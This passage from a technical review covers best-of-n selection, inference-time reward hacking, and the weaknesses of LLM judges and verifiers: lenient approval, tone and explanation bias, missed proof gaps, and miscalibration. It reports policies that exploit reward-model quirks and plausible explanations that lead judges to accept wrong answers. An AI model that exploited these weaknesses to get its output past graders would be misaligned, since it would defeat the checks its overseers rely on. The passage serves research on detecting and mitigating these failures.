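In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and up to 8,192 candidates. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the largest gain at any number of candidates, n. For a reward model with 600 million parameters, this peak gain followed a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation, and one with ln M in place of √(ln M) explained 99.0%. Under both formulas, more preference data brings steeply diminishing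 returns. If they continued to hold beyond 300,000 comparisons, a second improvement as large as the one between 600 and 300,000 would require about 4,000 times as many comparisons as 300,000 under the first formula and 500 times as many under the second.

The theory also suggests that the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, because limited training data gives the model limited information about which answers are best.

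Both experiments defined "true quality" as the score of a larger reward model. The results therefore show how a small model's scores differ from a large one's, but they don't reveal errors that both models share.

### Why the risk grows with n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the scorer's error on the selected answer without assuming normal distributions. The chance that a particular answer appears among n candidates is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so best-of-n can return it at most n times as often as the model alone would. If the scorer's squared error averages ε² over single draws from the model, it averages at most nε² over selected answers, so the root-mean-square error on selected answers is at most ε√n.

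For quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the expected shortfall from a better policy is at most about

C/n + ε√n.

The coverage coefficient C is large when the better policy relies on answers that the model seldom gives. As the number of candidates grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because the pool also takes in rare, inaccurately scored answers. With C = 5 and a scorer error of ε = 0.05, the sum of the two terms is lowest at about 34 candidates. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises that number only to 100.

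This is an upper limit, and many scorers will do better. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall does grow like √n. They also prove that even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can leave a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3) where other methods can achieve one proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046.

### Trusting the top score less

Best-of-n uses n for two purposes, to find good answers and to set how strongly the score counts. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each candidate with score r the weight

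max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where β controls the amount of caution and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. Take four candidates that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, with β = 0.1. Then λ is 0.6 and the weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The first answer is returned with probability 75% and the second with 25%.

The largest possible weight depends on β, not on n, so a very large pool cannot make a rare, overrated answer arbitrarily likely. The algorithm's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible. On GSM8K, its accuracy held as n grew, while best-of-n's eventually fell. The algorithm needs a second batch of samples because it uses the first only to set λ, and the user still has to choose β.

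*Soft best-of-n* also picks a candidate at random, but a candidate with score r is chosen with probability proportional to e^(λr). For scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and λ = 5, the probabilities are 69%, 25% and 6%. A very large λ reproduces best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives every candidate the same probability. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called HedgeTune for choosing λ, or n in ordinary best-of-n.

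HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with known scores and true quality. It replaces each score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1. The highest percentile among n candidates has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true quality of the selected answer for any n is the average true quality weighted by that density. HedgeTune searches for the n at which this average stops rising.

For example, suppose that true quality equals the percentile, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. Expected quality is then

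n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹.

Suppose a predictor's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each score equals the answer's chance of being correct, except that answers in the top 5% of scores are always wrong. If the highest-scoring candidate is selected, expected accuracy is 0.45 with one candidate, peaks at 0.62 with four and drops to 0.07 with 50. The drop occurs because a pool of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one of these overrated answers, which is then selected over every better candidate.

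Khalaf and colleagues state that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point, which would make the peak easy to find. This is safe to assume only if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A scorer with several separate weaknesses could produce several turns.

In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, true quality was set to fall as the score rose within the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. With trained reward models, tuning kept quality near its peak. The main drawback is that tuning needs a labelled sample. Using a single λ for all questions also loses some accuracy on those where the top-scored answer was right.

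In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested soft selection in robotics, where the candidates are short sequences of movements. They added errors to a simulator that scored 75 candidates at each decision. For three kinds of error, the best soft setting raised safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, from 47.8% to 52.2% and from 44.5% to 45.8%. The best setting differed for each kind of error, and the researchers chose it after seeing the results. Chance or some other benefit of random choice may account for part of the gain, because 53.0% is higher than the 49.8% that best-of-n reached with an error-free simulator.

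Best-of-Tails, proposed by Hsu, Lei and Chen in 2026, adjusts how cautiously it selects answers according to how common extreme scores are. According to Yano and colleagues, its theory supports picking the top score when extreme scores are rare and choosing more cautiously when they are common. They object that the overall distribution is not decisive, because if most of the extreme scores belong to correct answers, a cautious choice would mean passing over good answers.

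### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Randomizing the choice treats every high score with the same suspicion. A more selective approach lowers the score only of answers unlike those on which the scorer is reliable. In April 2026, Yu, Wu and Block, in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal values on the answering model's typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so its squared error can serve as a penalty:

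adjusted score = reward − λ × squared prediction error.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per question, and OASST, an open reward model, scored them. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two benchmarks test whether it transfers. One of these, BigBench-Hard, is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
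|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone, best n | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward alone, n = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty, n = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, n = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered the whole loss and added almost two points. It recovered about half of the loss on MATH-500 and 60% on BigBench-Hard, but on those two benchmarks, ignoring the reward and returning the most familiar answer worked even better. With 512 candidates, the reward model evidently hurt accuracy there more than it helped. A stronger scorer might leave less loss for the penalty to recover.

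The method needs no correctness labels, but it does need a training set of typical answers and access to the reward model's internal values. Calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as calculating the reward. Accuracy also depends on the penalty's weight, λ. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8. Because the penalty applies to any unfamiliar answer, it also lowers the scores of those that are unusually good.

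### Stopping when the scores split into two groups

Another way to avoid the drop in accuracy is to stop sampling before it starts. The formula for n* requires the means and spreads of the scores of correct and wrong answers, which are unknown in deployment. Yano and colleagues estimate them by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the scores seen so far, treating the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower distribution has the wider spread and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of candidates already drawn, the system stops and returns the highest-scored candidate.

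The table shows accuracy on the pairs where reward hacking occurred. "Peak" is the highest accuracy at any tested n from 32 to 8,192. The last column gives the saving across all pairs.

| Reward model | Peak | 8,192 candidates | With early stopping | Loss recovered | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 16.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 34% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 26.1% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 26% | 21% |
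| Skywork, 8 billion | 16.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 44% | 32% |

Early stopping recovered between a quarter and just under half of the loss. Over all pairs, accuracy at 8,192 candidates barely changed for the three Skywork models and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth model. At smaller budgets, the rule sometimes stopped too soon. With the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and a 1,024-candidate budget, it lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points.

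The saved computation may matter more than the recovered accuracy, since a system can use it on other questions. At an average of 1,024 samples per question, the rule reached 33.9%, compared with 32.2% for the best competing stopping rule with a result at that sample count.

The fitted groups may not correspond to correct and wrong answers. On about 11% of problems, wrong answers had the higher average score, which reverses the labels, but the researchers found that this could trigger a harmful stop on only 1.4% of problems. If every candidate is wrong, the fit can still produce two groups. The rule never stops before 32 candidates because the estimate of n* is unreliable for smaller pools, so it cannot help a system that draws only eight.

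## Why selectors prefer fluent but wrong answers

Extra candidates lower accuracy only when some wrong answers outscore the correct ones, and those wrong answers tend to read well. Yu and colleagues give an example of a wrong answer that a reward model placed in the 99.8th percentile of scored answers. In the problem, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does four times as much as David. Sarah does 400 pounds, and the task is to find the difference between Raymond's amount and David's. The correct answer is 100 pounds, since Raymond does 200 and David does 100.

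The high-scoring answer uses numbered steps and a variable for each amount. It defines x as David's laundry and correctly finds that x is 100. It then sets Raymond's amount at half of x, when it should be half of Sarah's. That gives 50 pounds for Raymond and a difference of 50. Apart from this error, every line follows from the one before.

For another question, the reward model placed a short correct answer near the bottom of the ranking. That answer's score was 0.31, higher than the wrong answer's 0.15, so the scale again varied between questions. Two hand-picked examples can't show how common such errors are. Larger experiments point to several separate causes.

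### Length, habits and tone

Preference reward models learn raters' habits as well as their judgments of quality. One way to find these habits is to train a language model to raise the reward model's score and see what it starts to write. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this for clinical counselling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

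The reward model's score rose throughout training, but quality on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Training optimises a score much more strongly than choosing among eight candidates does, so selection would not produce such extreme habits. But the score has the same bias in both cases, so it favours any candidate with the rewarded habit.

The bias towards length has partly reversed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared judges from 2024 and 2026 on pairs of answers, some of them padded with extra text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, favored padded answers, but all five 2026 judges penalized padding, even when the padded answer was better. A developer who corrects for the old preference for long answers could therefore make a current judge worse.

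Tone had a larger effect. The researchers tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed option instead of writing text, on answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in each pair reach the right result, and the better one is only clearer and more coherent, so the models were not choosing wrong answers. The rewriting may also have made the better answer less clear, in which case tone explains only part of the drop.

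### Approving by default

Some judges approve too many answers, regardless of how the answers are written. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters could mark answers as correct or incorrect. The three best, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, were right 89% to 90% of the time when they gave one-word verdicts. In about 60–65% of their errors, they approved a wrong answer, even though the prompt included the reference answer.

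That figure is a share of errors, not an error rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge makes 105 errors, 65 of them approvals of wrong answers. The judge then approves about a third of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

A selector normally has no reference answer, which makes judging harder. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 verifiers without one. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems. A step counted as correct only if the solution also justified it. The weaker verifiers accepted almost every step.

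The individual rates follow from two published averages. If A is the ordinary average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, and F is their harmonic mean, the two shares are

A ± √(A² − AF).

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 1.1 |
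| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98% | 10% | 1.1 |

Because the ratios are so close to 1, approval by either of the last two verifiers is almost no evidence of correctness. GPT-5, the best verifier in the test, accurately classified at least 78% of correct steps and at least 78% of wrong ones.

When a judge approves every answer, all the candidates tie, so the selector in effect picks one at random rather than favoring fluent errors over correct answers. The result for escalation is worse, because the system almost never sends a wrong answer to the stronger model.

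How strictly a weak judge grades can also depend on how the prompt describes its role. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient and give partial credit, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, because it began to accept wrong answers that had plausible reasoning. The same instruction changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by only 0.1 points.

### Overlooking missing steps

A proof can consist entirely of true statements and still be incomplete. Pandit and colleagues found that Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open verifier, repeatedly accepted partial arguments.

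In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a problem from the 2023 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. It showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere, which would mean that their coefficients match. But expressions can be equal at one point and have different coefficients, as x + 1 and 2x do at x = 1. The human annotator marked the step as wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B marked it as correct and did not mention the unsupported generalization.

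In another case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number α as a whole number m plus a fraction β. Its proof covered odd m and β of at least 2/3, but left out even m with β below 1/3, such as α = 2.1. Seed-OSS-36B accepted this step too.

We can't tell from these verdicts why the verifier missed the gaps. It may have filled in the missing argument itself, or never checked for one. Answering models can also hide a gap by making up a claim to fill it. In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to prove a given conclusion in as many ways as possible, and found that the models frequently made up intermediate claims to reach it.

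Judges do detect some broken reasoning. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues deliberately broke the reasoning in the better of two answers, and a typical typed decision model's probability of choosing that answer fell by 0.83. But those models were given a sound answer alongside the broken one, and the question had a definite answer. Detecting that an olympiad proof is incomplete is much harder when the proof is judged alone.

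### Strong models make errors that are harder to see

A better answering model makes fewer errors, but verifiers catch a smaller share of them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's answers. As verifiers, the models wrote out their reasoning before each verdict and had no reference answers.

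The true-positive rate, the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest answering models. The true-negative rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, fell as the answering models became stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

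Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 1 / 0.32 ≈ 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1 / 0.83 ≈ 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. The judge is therefore useful for selecting among the weaker model's answers but nearly useless for the stronger model's.

Easier questions do not explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues calculated true-negative rates only on problems that every answering model had got wrong at least once. The shared Qwen family may explain part of it, since models tend to accept more errors from their own family. But the decline appeared with nearly all the judges and in all three subjects, so the shared family cannot be the main cause.

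In the examples the researchers read, weak models contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Strong models typically made an error early on, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, as in the laundry answer. A separate language model checked a larger sample and found fewer obvious mistakes as the answering models got stronger. Pandit and colleagues saw a similar pattern in olympiad proofs. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of their three answering models, and its errors were the easiest to catch for every verifier they compared.

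With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the stronger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5 on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems. When the answering models were strong, filtering added at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones.

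Judges sometimes also reject correct answers because they make mistakes themselves. They often solve the problem and compare their solution with the candidate answer. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. Harder problems therefore led judges to reject more correct answers, but had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught.

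### A laxer standard or worse judgment?

Most candidates include an explanation as well as an answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) isolated the effect of the explanation in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 judges an image, a question and an answer, and changed only the text that accompanied the answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

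| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification affected the judges as much as an argument written to persuade. But the judges also stopped rejecting many correct answers, so the fall in the first column does not show that they became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

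Signal detection theory separates these effects. Let w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and r the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Then

discrimination d′ = z(w) − z(r)

strictness c = ½[z(w) + z(r)].

Based on the averages in the table, a plain justification raises discrimination from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge and found the same pattern. Average strictness fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, while discrimination rose by 0.04 to 0.09, an increase that could be due to chance. On average, explanations made the judges more lenient but not clearly worse at discriminating.

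A laxer standard affects escalation more directly than selection. In this test, a plain justification raised the number of accepted wrong answers from about 55 to 67, so a system that escalates every rejected answer would fail to escalate 12 more errors. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, so a developer who monitors only overall accuracy would hardly notice the additional accepted errors.

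Explanations change the ranking only if they raise some answers' scores more than others. A wrong answer with a convincing explanation could then overtake a correct one. Cai and colleagues had judges rate answers one at a time, so their experiment does not show how often this happens.

The effect of an explanation depended on its content. Generic text that supported no particular answer made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation from a different question made them much stricter. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, 36–39% passed with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with generic text.

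Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasion. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93% correctly on their own, but persuasive text still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

Seeing an explanation lowered the share of wrong answers that the open models rejected by about 20 percentage points, but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. For Luna, a plain justification raised the share from 28.1% to 38.5%. An explanation can help a judge that checks it against the image, so removing explanations from every candidate would not be a safe general fix.

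### Calibrated on average, biased in particular cases

Lukassen and colleagues ran a broader set of bias tests on eight typed decision models and seven conventional judges. Each test adds a cue, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, or swaps the order of the answers. The measure of bias is the *excess*:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change when the same prompt is sent again.

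Subtracting the second share removes changes due to chance. One of the twelve tests puts a flaw in the better answer's reasoning, so the verdict should change, unlike in the other tests. Here the excess measures how often the judge overlooks the flaw.

| Judges | Average excess | Excess when answers swap places |
|---|---|---|
| Two from 2024 | 8.7% to 14.0% | 21% to 37% |
| Five from 2026 | 8.6% to 11.3% | 6% or less |
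| Eight typed decision models from 2026 | 7.8% to 13.4% | Up to 24% |

Position bias has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges, but their average excess is no lower than the 8.7% of GPT-4o, the better of the two 2024 judges. Emotional tone and citations still affect them at least as much as they affected the 2024 judges. Every typed decision model was biased, meaning its excess was reliably above 5%, in at least three of the twelve tests.

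The typed decision models also return probabilities, so the researchers could measure their calibration using the expected calibration error. This metric groups verdicts by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On pairs of answers to varied user requests, Perplexity Decider had an error of only 0.07. But when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, 26% of its verdicts changed beyond chance, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B, the language model it was built from.

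These findings are consistent because the calibration figure comes from prompts without the added cue. Even over a mixture of prompts, good average calibration can hide a bias. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in every verdict, and a cue favours the better answer in half the cases and the worse answer in the other half. If the judge is right 95% of the time when the cue favours the better answer and 65% of the time when it favours the worse one, it is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident whenever the cue favours the worse answer.

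Adding an invented citation to an answer made the typed decision models trust that answer less. A typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, but fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A test that placed every citation on the worse answer would have made this bias look like good judgment. Distrusting an invented citation may be reasonable, though, and the researchers did not test real ones.

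Low confidence partly predicts bias. In most of the tests, the cue reversed 30% of verdicts with confidence below 60%, but only 3% of those with confidence above 90%. A system that escalates uncertain verdicts would therefore catch many reversals. It would miss those caused by an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer, because these cues also reversed confident verdicts.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

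The simplest remedy for position bias is to query the model twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the probabilities. This removes the bias because each answer appears once in each position. For the typed decision models, it doubled the number of model calls and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Instructions can make a lax judge stricter. Cai and colleagues tested five prompts on ten judges, with persuasive explanations in every test. The most effective prompt, an instruction to decide conservatively, raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average. Instructing the judge to answer the question itself before judging raised it by 13%. The conservative prompt gained 22.7 points with Gemma 3-12B but lost one point with InternVL3.5-8B. Results varied too much for a general recommendation, so developers have to test the prompt on the judge they use.

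More reasoning helps some judges and harms others. On the olympiad proofs, raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort improved its balanced score, the harmonic mean F, from 61 to 75. A majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain. But Qwen2.5-3B, one of the small judges that Laddha and colleagues tested, became less accurate with more reasoning. Its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 96.0% with one-word verdicts to 85.5% with long reasoning. The additional errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct reasoning and a wrong result, where the judge followed the argument instead of checking it.

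#### Checking step by step

More encouragingly, Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. They had each of the three answering models check its own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps the model labelled correctly was higher than the share it had got right.

This is a low standard. A verifier that accepts every step labels only the correct steps correctly, so the share of steps it labels correctly equals the share that are correct. In a solution with six correct steps and four wrong ones, it gets six labels right. A verifier that rejects two of the wrong steps and one correct step gets seven right, but it still accepts half the wrong steps. The result therefore shows that the models rejected more wrong steps than correct ones, but not that they checked reliably. It also comes from only 80 problems, and the researchers did not use the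 verdicts to select among candidates.

#### Symbolic checks

A theorem prover rejects any formal argument that has a gap. In LogicGraph, a language model translates each step of a written proof into formal logic. The prover then tests whether the step follows from the premises the proof cites for it, and whether the conclusion follows from all the premises used. If a route to the conclusion needs two premises and the proof uses only one, the proof fails the check.

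Wu and colleagues found that the symbolic method agreed with human experts' verdicts on 95% of whole proofs, compared with 71% to 84% for three language-model judges that also had a reference solution.

Translation is the method's weak point, because if the language model adds a missing premise while translating, the prover will accept an argument that isn't in the original text. The LogicGraph problems also suit the method unusually well because the researchers generated them from formal logic. The researchers measured the method's agreement with experts but did not test selection. The symbolic checker for causal graphs did improve selection, but it too relied on an exact rule, which most everyday questions lack.

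#### Penalties for discovered flaws

Where no exact rule exists, developers can look for the habits that a scorer wrongly rewards and subtract points for them. Baldo and colleagues automated this during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent responses with their scores and proposed at most one new penalty for an undesirable pattern that the reward model seemed to favour. A judge then checked each response for all the active patterns, and the reward became

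reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of patterns found.

Late in training, average benchmark scores were higher with penalties than without them (3.84 against 3.39 for counselling, and 60.8 against 56.0 for creative writing). The reward model's score was lower with penalties in both tasks, so choosing by that score alone would have meant choosing the worse system. Without penalties, over 90% of counselling replies contained at least one of the 20 patterns found. Retraining the reward model on these patterns did not stop the problem, and adding penalties still gave better results.

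All of this evidence comes from training. The same formula could adjust candidates' scores before selection, but Baldo and colleagues did not test that. Many of the patterns are harmless in one answer and become a problem only through repetition, as with "Okay", so penalizing them might not improve the choice among eight candidates. A developer would also need to collect many past selections to find the patterns, because a single pool is too small.

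The penalty on unfamiliar answers has been tested in selection with up to 512 candidates. It moved the wrong laundry answer from the top of the ranking to 996th of 1,000. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the answer's format, since it lacked the final line the prompt required. A correctly formatted answer with the same algebra error might not have been penalized.

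## What calibration adds to a good ranking

Selection only requires a scorer to rank a correct answer first. But a system that uses the score to decide whether to accept an answer, or how many answers to draw, treats the score as a probability, which works only if the scorer is calibrated.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

Suppose that a scorer rates 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and uses only three different scores.

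| Score | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.04 |

Each score equals the share of correct answers, so this scorer is perfectly calibrated. Its *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy over bins of similar scores, is therefore zero. In general,

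ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share correct in the bin|.

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predictor's score and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it needs no bins. Lower is better for both measures. *AUROC* measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

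The next table compares the original scores with their squares and with a scorer that gives every answer 0.6, the average accuracy.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accepted at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.156 | 0.825 | 70 answers, 54 correct |
| Squared | 0.156 | 0.184 | 0.825 | 40 answers, 36 correct |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 | 100 answers, 60 correct |

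Squaring the scores changes neither AUROC nor any best-of-n choice, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 now rejects 30 answers that have a 60% chance of being correct. The constant scorer is perfectly calibrated, but its selections are random and any threshold accepts either every answer or none.

Park and colleagues warn that ECE can reward this kind of collapse. The Brier score penalises it, but Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that the score mixes calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A lower Brier score therefore does not prove better calibration. AUROC has a weakness too when computed over many questions at once, because it then also rewards recognising easy questions.

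In Park and colleagues' tests, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was badly calibrated but selected answers well. It raised one reasoning model's accuracy on the MATH500 competition problems from 75.6% with a single answer to 86.4% when it chose among 64. ReasonEval-7B was better calibrated from the start, but the answers it chose from 64 were right only 62.8% of the time, less often than a single random answer.

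In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) report two scorers that each had an AUROC of 0.88 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. The ECE was 0.12 for a small network that reads the answering model's hidden states and 0.22 for the same Qwen process reward model.

A judge's grades can be both uninformative and badly scaled. According to *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), an untrained Qwen3-8B judge gave most answers 10 out of 10, and about half the answers at each grade were correct. Replacing every grade with 0.5 would have calibrated the judge without making it more useful. Training it as a verifier spread out the grades and brought them much closer to the observed accuracy.

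### Correcting the scale

The simplest calibration methods leave the scorer unchanged and use labelled answers to fit a rising curve from its scores to probabilities. *Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a and b, and converts a raw score z into σ(az + b), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. *Temperature scaling* fits one number, T, and divides the raw scores by it.

Platt scaling and temperature scaling can both work well on familiar questions. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Platt scaling on a Llama model's answers to the MMLU exam questions, which reduced ECE on held-out questions from 0.183 to 0.090. Temperature scaling reduced an image classifier's ECE from 0.262 to 0.030. Neither method changes the order of the scores, so neither can improve selection.

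Improving the scorer can help more than recalibrating its scores. Terven and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which of Qwen3-14B's answers to factual questions to show. One used the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, and the other used a separate scorer trained on 8,000 labelled answers. They recalibrated both with the same 500 questions and tested them at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On the TriviaQA questions, using the model's own estimate, the system showed 20.2% of answers, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Using the trained scorer, it showed 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong.

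The advantage shrank on a second set of questions, NQ-Open, where the researchers reused the TriviaQA calibration. The trained scorer still beat the model's own estimate, but showing no answers would have been better than using either under the study's penalty for wrong answers.

### Why the winning score is too high

Even a scorer with no overall bias tends to overrate the answer it selects. Suppose an answer's quality and the scorer's error are independent standard normal variables, and the score is their sum. The error averages zero over all answers, but the selected answer usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because the scorer overrates it.

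| Candidates | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With more candidates the winner gets better, but the overestimate grows too, from 1.0 to 1.7. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula. If V is the variance of the error, λ the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality, and m the average highest value among n standard normal draws, then

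average overestimate = m × √(V(1 − λ)).

Here V is 1, λ is 0.5 and m is 1.42 for eight candidates, which gives 1.0.

The overestimate does not make the choice worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same point about experiments that compare several treatments, where the loss from a bad choice depends only on which treatment the experimenter picks, not on its estimated value. The overestimate does cause harm when the system compares the winning score with a fixed threshold, because an answer that should fail can pass if its score is too high.

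In the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, the gap between predicted and true reward widened without any gain in quality. When the robot had to place a frying pan and the simulator had the wrong object positions, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the winner's predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while its true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

In the example with normal distributions, multiplying every score by λ = 1/2 removes the overestimate. The winning scores of 2.0 and 3.3 become 1.0 and 1.7, which match the winners' average quality. The same factor works for any number of candidates, because an answer with score s has an expected quality of s/2 whether or not it beat the others.

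Averaging several scorers also reduces the overestimate, but shared errors limit the benefit, as they do when judges vote. According to Arbuzov's formulas, averaging four scorers lowers the overestimate from 1.0 to 0.70 when there are eight candidates and the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and adding more scorers cannot lower it below 0.58 in this case.

### When all answers to a question share an error

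Halving the scores works because the error in each answer's score is independent. It does not correct errors that affect all answers to a question equally, such as the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores or a tendency to overrate answers on one topic.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the correction for this case. It treats a question's average score separately from each answer's lead over that average. If quality averages zero, then

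expected quality = w × (score − average score) + v × average score,

w = Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(own error)],

v = Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(own error) + n × Var(shared error)].

If all three variances are 1 and there are eight candidates, the weight on an answer's lead over the others (w) is 1/2, and the weight on the average score (v) is only 1/10.

| Question | Average score | Top score | Top score halved | Expected quality |
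|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

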